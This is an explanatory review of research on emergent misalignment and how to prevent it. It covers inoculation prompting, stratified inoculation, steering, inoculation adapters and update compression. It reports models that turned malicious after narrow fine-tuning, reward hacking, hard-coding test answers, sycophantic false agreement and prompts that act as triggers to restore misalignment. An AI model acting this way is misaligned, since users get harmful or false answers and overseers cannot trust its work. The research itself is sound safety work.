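Fine-tuning can also cause faults that have no obvious connection to the training data. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write code with security flaws, and the models began to misbehave on other subjects, for example by promoting anti-human views. Researchers can use this effect, called emergent misalignment, to test directly for a shared cause by changing how a model learns the narrow fault and then measuring the other faults.

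*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) reproduced emergent misalignment in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with three datasets. One contained insecure code, and another reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task as intended. The third contained only unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Similar datasets of secure code, honest solutions and popular tastes did not cause it.

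The researchers asked each model eight open-ended questions, 100 times each, and another model scored the answers. All three datasets increased the share of misaligned answers. Since recorder solos are harmless, the models can't simply have generalised from harmful examples. Tan and colleagues suggest that the models took the odd answers as a sign of malicious intent and became more malicious in general.

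### How inoculation prompting works

If that explanation is right, giving the model another reason for the odd answers should prevent the broader faults. Inoculation prompting does this in four steps:

1. Write an instruction that asks for the unwanted trait, such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant."
2. Add it to the training examples, and leave the answers as they are.
3. Fine-tune the model as usual.
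4. Remove the instruction when people use the model.

The idea resembles product of experts, where a bias model accounts for the shortcut, so the main model has less to learn from that shortcut. Here the instruction accounts for the trait. Suppose a training answer is in Spanish and the model gives its first word a probability of 1%. The training signal on that word is 0.99. If the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" raises the probability to 90%, the signal falls to 0.10, so training changes the model less.

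Tan and colleagues tested this by training the open model Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems whose answers were all written in Spanish and in capital letters. The table shows how often the trained model displayed only one of these two traits when told to be helpful and concise.

| Instruction during training | English in capitals | Spanish without capitals |
|---|---|---|
| None about language or capitals | 2% | 0% |
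| Asks for Spanish | 75% | 0% |
| Asks for capitals | 0% | 96% |

After training with the instruction to speak Spanish, the model usually answered in capitalised English, even though none of the training answers were in capitalised English. It did so 75% of the time when the test prompt included a request to be concise, and 35% of the time without that request.

In another experiment, the researchers first taught the model that "Bob" speaks Spanish and "Alice" writes in capitals. "You are Bob" then worked about as well as directly telling the model to speak Spanish, but "You are Alice" worked less well than directly telling it to use capitals. The instruction therefore seems to work through the behaviour it brings out in the model rather than through its exact words.

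### Effects on the broad faults and the wanted skill

The "malicious, evil" instruction greatly reduced emergent misalignment from all three datasets. The models still showed the narrow behaviour they had trained on, such as writing insecure code, even without the instruction. Fine-tuning on insecure code lowered scores somewhat below the original model's on GPQA and MMLU, two tests of general knowledge and reasoning, but the scores were about the same with and without inoculation.

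This is fairly good evidence for a shared cause. The training answers were identical, and the models learned the narrow behaviour either way, but the misalignment elsewhere nearly disappeared. Changing the supposed cause in other ways gave similar results. An instruction describing the assistant as harmless except for subtle errors in code also prevented most of the misalignment, while a similar instruction that didn't mention the errors failed to do so. Betley and colleagues had earlier prevented emergent misalignment by having users request the insecure code for teaching.

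However, the main measure averages over all eight questions, so it doesn't show whether every kind of misbehaviour shrank equally. Tan and colleagues also found that the effect depended on wording. "You are malicious" reduced misalignment to almost zero, but "You are evil" was much less effective.

Similar evidence comes from reinforcement learning, where a model learns from scores on its own attempts. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, cite a 2025 Anthropic study of reward hacking in production training, where inoculation prompting reduced the resulting emergent misalignment by 75–90%. They also warn that, because the instruction asks for the unwanted strategies, it can lead a model to explore them more during reinforcement learning.

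### Do faults from the same data always shrink together?

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, found two faults that came from the same training answers but needed separate corrections. They trained a small model on mathematics conversations in which the user proposed a correct answer and the assistant praised the user before checking it. The model learned to praise users, and also to agree with them when they were wrong. Instructions that asked for praise during training reduced the praise afterwards, but mostly left the false agreement unchanged or made it worse. Instructions to behave as if the user was correct reduced the false agreement.

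The models in their experiments retained the intended skill fairly well. Most of the instructions that reduced false agreement also slightly lowered accuracy on the mathematics task, but raised it on a different task. In another experiment, they trained Qwen 2 only on programs that passed one visible test by hard-coding its answer. With two of the four instructions, the model wrote correct programs more often than before training. From those examples, it may have learned to follow the request and write valid code without learning to cheat.

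Wichers and colleagues also tested a spurious feature like the one in Waterbirds. They trained Llama 3 to rate the sentiment of restaurant reviews from 0 to 4, using data in which every review that mentioned ambiance scored 3 or 4 and every other review scored 0 to 2. During training, they instructed the model that reviews mentioning ambiance have higher sentiment. On test reviews with the opposite correlation, the best instruction recovered most of the accuracy lost by training on the biased data. Instructions that named food or shoe size instead of ambiance did much worse.

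That test cannot show the effect on in-distribution accuracy. Ambiance perfectly separated high ratings from low ones in the training data, so a model that ignored it would probably do worse on similar reviews.

### Leakage and unintended triggers

Inoculation prompting doesn't remove the unwanted behaviour completely. Tan and colleagues could bring the misalignment back with the prompt "You are evil", and to some extent even with "You write secure code". Models trained on insecure code meant for teaching sometimes gave misaligned answers when told that the user was teaching a cybersecurity class. The original model did not, so the prompt alone didn't cause those answers.

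*Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports the same problem in inoculated GPT-4.1 models, which gave misaligned answers under harmless system prompts. Riché and colleagues found that instructions can also act as triggers if they contradict the inoculation prompt, copy its structure or share some of its words. A test with only the usual prompt would miss these failures, and the shared cause would seem to have disappeared.

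Other limits concern the wanted behaviour and the training procedure:

- The correction can spread to a wanted trait. In GPT-4.1, inoculating against Spanish also made the model learn capital letters less well.
- The model must already be able to follow the instruction. Instructions that brought out more of the unwanted behaviour before training usually worked better, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of Wichers and colleagues' experiments.
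- Small changes in wording can matter. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced false agreement far more than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave".
- In two of the six models that Wichers and colleagues tested, inoculation made the model more willing to misbehave on request.
- Their early experiments suggest that the protection may weaken with longer training.

### Using a few clean examples

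Standard inoculation gives the model no examples of the wanted behaviour without the inoculation prompt. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, 2026) introduces stratified inoculation prompting, which adds such examples. The method needs a small set of clean examples that show the wanted trait but not the unwanted one. It repeats these often and pairs them with many ordinary prompts, including some that contradict the inoculation prompt. All the other examples get the inoculation prompt.

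The clean examples were 5% of the data, and repeating them raised their share of training to 25%. Across six pairs of traits, this method kept more of the wanted trait on average than standard inoculation, and the unwanted trait appeared less often under unrelated prompts. Emergent misalignment was lower in all three experiments that used harmful advice about sports, money or medicine.

Repeating the same clean examples under the inoculation prompt helped less, so part of the gain came from varying the prompts. The clean examples also had to show the desired trait. In an experiment where the model was meant to learn French but not capital letters, clean examples in ordinary English prevented the capitals, but the model then wrote little French.

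The method is sensitive to faulty examples that end up in the clean set, because they train the model to show the unwanted trait under ordinary prompts. Clean examples among the inoculated ones do little harm. When Dymkiewicz and colleagues deliberately replaced up to half of the inoculated answers with clean ones, the model's response to the inoculation prompt weakened roughly in proportion but did not disappear.

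### Preventative steering and inoculation adapters

An instruction can't bring out a behaviour that the model refuses to show or hasn't learned yet. Preventative steering, which Runjin Chen and colleagues proposed in 2025, instead pushes the model towards the unwanted trait during fine-tuning by adding a fixed set of numbers to its internal activity. Developers remove these numbers before anyone uses the model.

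Riché and colleagues' inoculation adapters replace the fixed numbers with a small trained addition to the model's weights:

1. Train the addition on examples that show only the unwanted trait.
2. Freeze it, attach it to the model, and train a second addition on the main data.
3. Discard the first addition and keep the second.

In one experiment, the main training data contained French written in a cipher that the model couldn't produce on request. The researchers wanted the model to learn French but not the cipher. Inoculation prompting failed to stop it from learning the cipher. With an inoculation adapter, the model learned ordinary French without reliably learning the cipher, even though its training included no unencoded French.

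The comparison covered nine experiments with five families of models. The basic adapter strongly suppressed unwanted traits but kept less of the wanted ones than inoculation prompting or preventative steering. A version that learned when to weaken the adapter kept about as much of the wanted traits as preventative steering and suppressed the unwanted ones more. The basic adapter also produced fewer and weaker unintended triggers than inoculation prompting. But results varied greatly between experiments, and the averages are too uncertain to show how much better the adapters are.

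### Adding ties during or after preference training

Moya and colleagues directly compared early and late correction. They trained one set of models on ordinary comparisons and ties together from the start. They trained another set on the ordinary comparisons first, and then for the same length of time on both. The table shows the results for Llama with all 2,000 ties. Sensitivity is the average squared margin between answers that should be equal, so lower is better.

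| Task and measure | No ties | Ties from the start | Ties added later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels, in-distribution accuracy | 97.8% | 97.9% | 98.6% |
| Hotels, unbiased accuracy | 73.4% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Hotels, sensitivity | 27.38 | 0.48 | 32.75 |
| Emojis, in-distribution accuracy | 96.1% | 92.6% | 96.4% |
| Emojis, unbiased accuracy | 71.1% | 84.0% | 81.7% |
| Emojis, sensitivity | 20.69 | 0.70 | 24.65 |

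Ties gave higher unbiased accuracy when they were present from the start. On the emoji task, adding them later kept most of the gain in unbiased accuracy and avoided the loss of in-distribution accuracy. On the hotel data, having them from the start was nine points better on unbiased data and lost less than a point in distribution.

Late correction raised unbiased accuracy without making the models less sensitive to the spurious features. This may be because further training enlarged all the margins, including those based on core features, so the core features determined the outcome of more comparisons.

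Timing did not always have this effect. With only 100 ties, late correction worked better than early correction on test data where the spurious correlation was reversed (67.3% against 55.9% on the hotels). In the linear simulation, both orders produced the same model because the loss has only one minimum. The late models had more training in total, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled.

### Compressing the fine-tuning update

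Some corrections need no further training at all. Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, subtract a model's original weights from its fine-tuned weights, which leaves the update that fine-tuning made. They split the update to each weight matrix into components, ordered by size:

update = σ<sub>1</sub>*u*<sub>1</sub>*v*<sub>1</sub><sup>T</sup> + σ<sub>2</sub>*u*<sub>2</sub>*v*<sub>2</sub><sup>T</sup> + …

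Each component responds to one direction in the layer's input (*v*) and changes one direction in its output (*u*), with strength σ. The researchers keep only the largest components and add them to the original weights. They suggest fine-tuning stores the main task in the large components and the shortcuts mostly in the small ones.

The experiments covered three language models on CivilComments, MNLI and two other text datasets. Keeping only the largest 5% to 20% of the components reduced the accuracy gap between majority and minority groups by 23% to 68%, while average accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. The choice of components mattered, since keeping the smallest ones instead quickly destroyed accuracy.

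But the average weights the two groups equally, so it can stay the same while in-distribution accuracy falls. Suppose a model is 90% accurate on the majority group and 70% on the minority, for an average of 80%. If compression cuts the gap by 68% without changing the average, majority accuracy falls to 83.2% and minority accuracy rises to 76.8%. If the majority group makes up 90% of ordinary data, in-distribution accuracy falls from 88.0% to 82.6%.

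Choosing how many components to keep also requires measuring the gap, which takes some group labels, even though the compression itself uses none. Some of the improvement may come simply from moving back towards the original model. In a test on film reviews, Sun and Troitskii added a marker to every negative review and to no others, and the fine-tuned model relied on the marker. Compression raised its accuracy from about 51% towards 87%, the original model's accuracy before fine-tuning.

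Their comparison with LoRA is also evidence about timing, because LoRA limits the number of components from the start of training. On CivilComments, the gap with LoRA was close to the gap with ordinary fine-tuning, while compressing the update after training reduced it further at similar accuracy in all three models. Sun and Troitskii suggest that a limit during training forces the model to store the task and the shortcut in the same few components, so the two can't be separated later.

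### Correcting for changes to the prompt

Language models also make more mistakes when a prompt contains typing errors or unusual formatting. Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, found that such changes often shift a model's output scores in a consistent direction. They used a simple regression to predict the shift from the model's internal features, then subtracted the predicted shift from the scores. The method needs clean and altered versions of some prompts, but not the correct answers.

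The table shows averages over classification tasks in which the changes had lowered accuracy by more than 1%. The last column is the relative change in accuracy on unaltered prompts.

| Model | Change to the prompt | Share of lost accuracy recovered | Effect on clean prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Formatting | 20% | −4.9% |
| Olmo-3-7B | Formatting | 68% | −3.7% |
| Qwen-3-8B | Formatting | 93% | −2.9% |
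| Llama-3.1-8B | Text | 66% | −16.4% |
| Olmo-3-7B | Text | 51% | −12.8% |
| Qwen-3-8B | Text | 55% | −1.1% |

Average accuracy on clean and altered prompts combined rose in all six rows, but someone whose users mostly send clean prompts could still see accuracy fall. The typing errors, unlike the emojis, had no link to the right answer, so a model can ignore them without losing accuracy. A system that could recognise altered prompts might apply the correction only to those. Zhou and colleagues instead added a penalty that limits how much the correction changes the scores on clean prompts. In one task, some penalty settings prevented any loss of accuracy on clean prompts.
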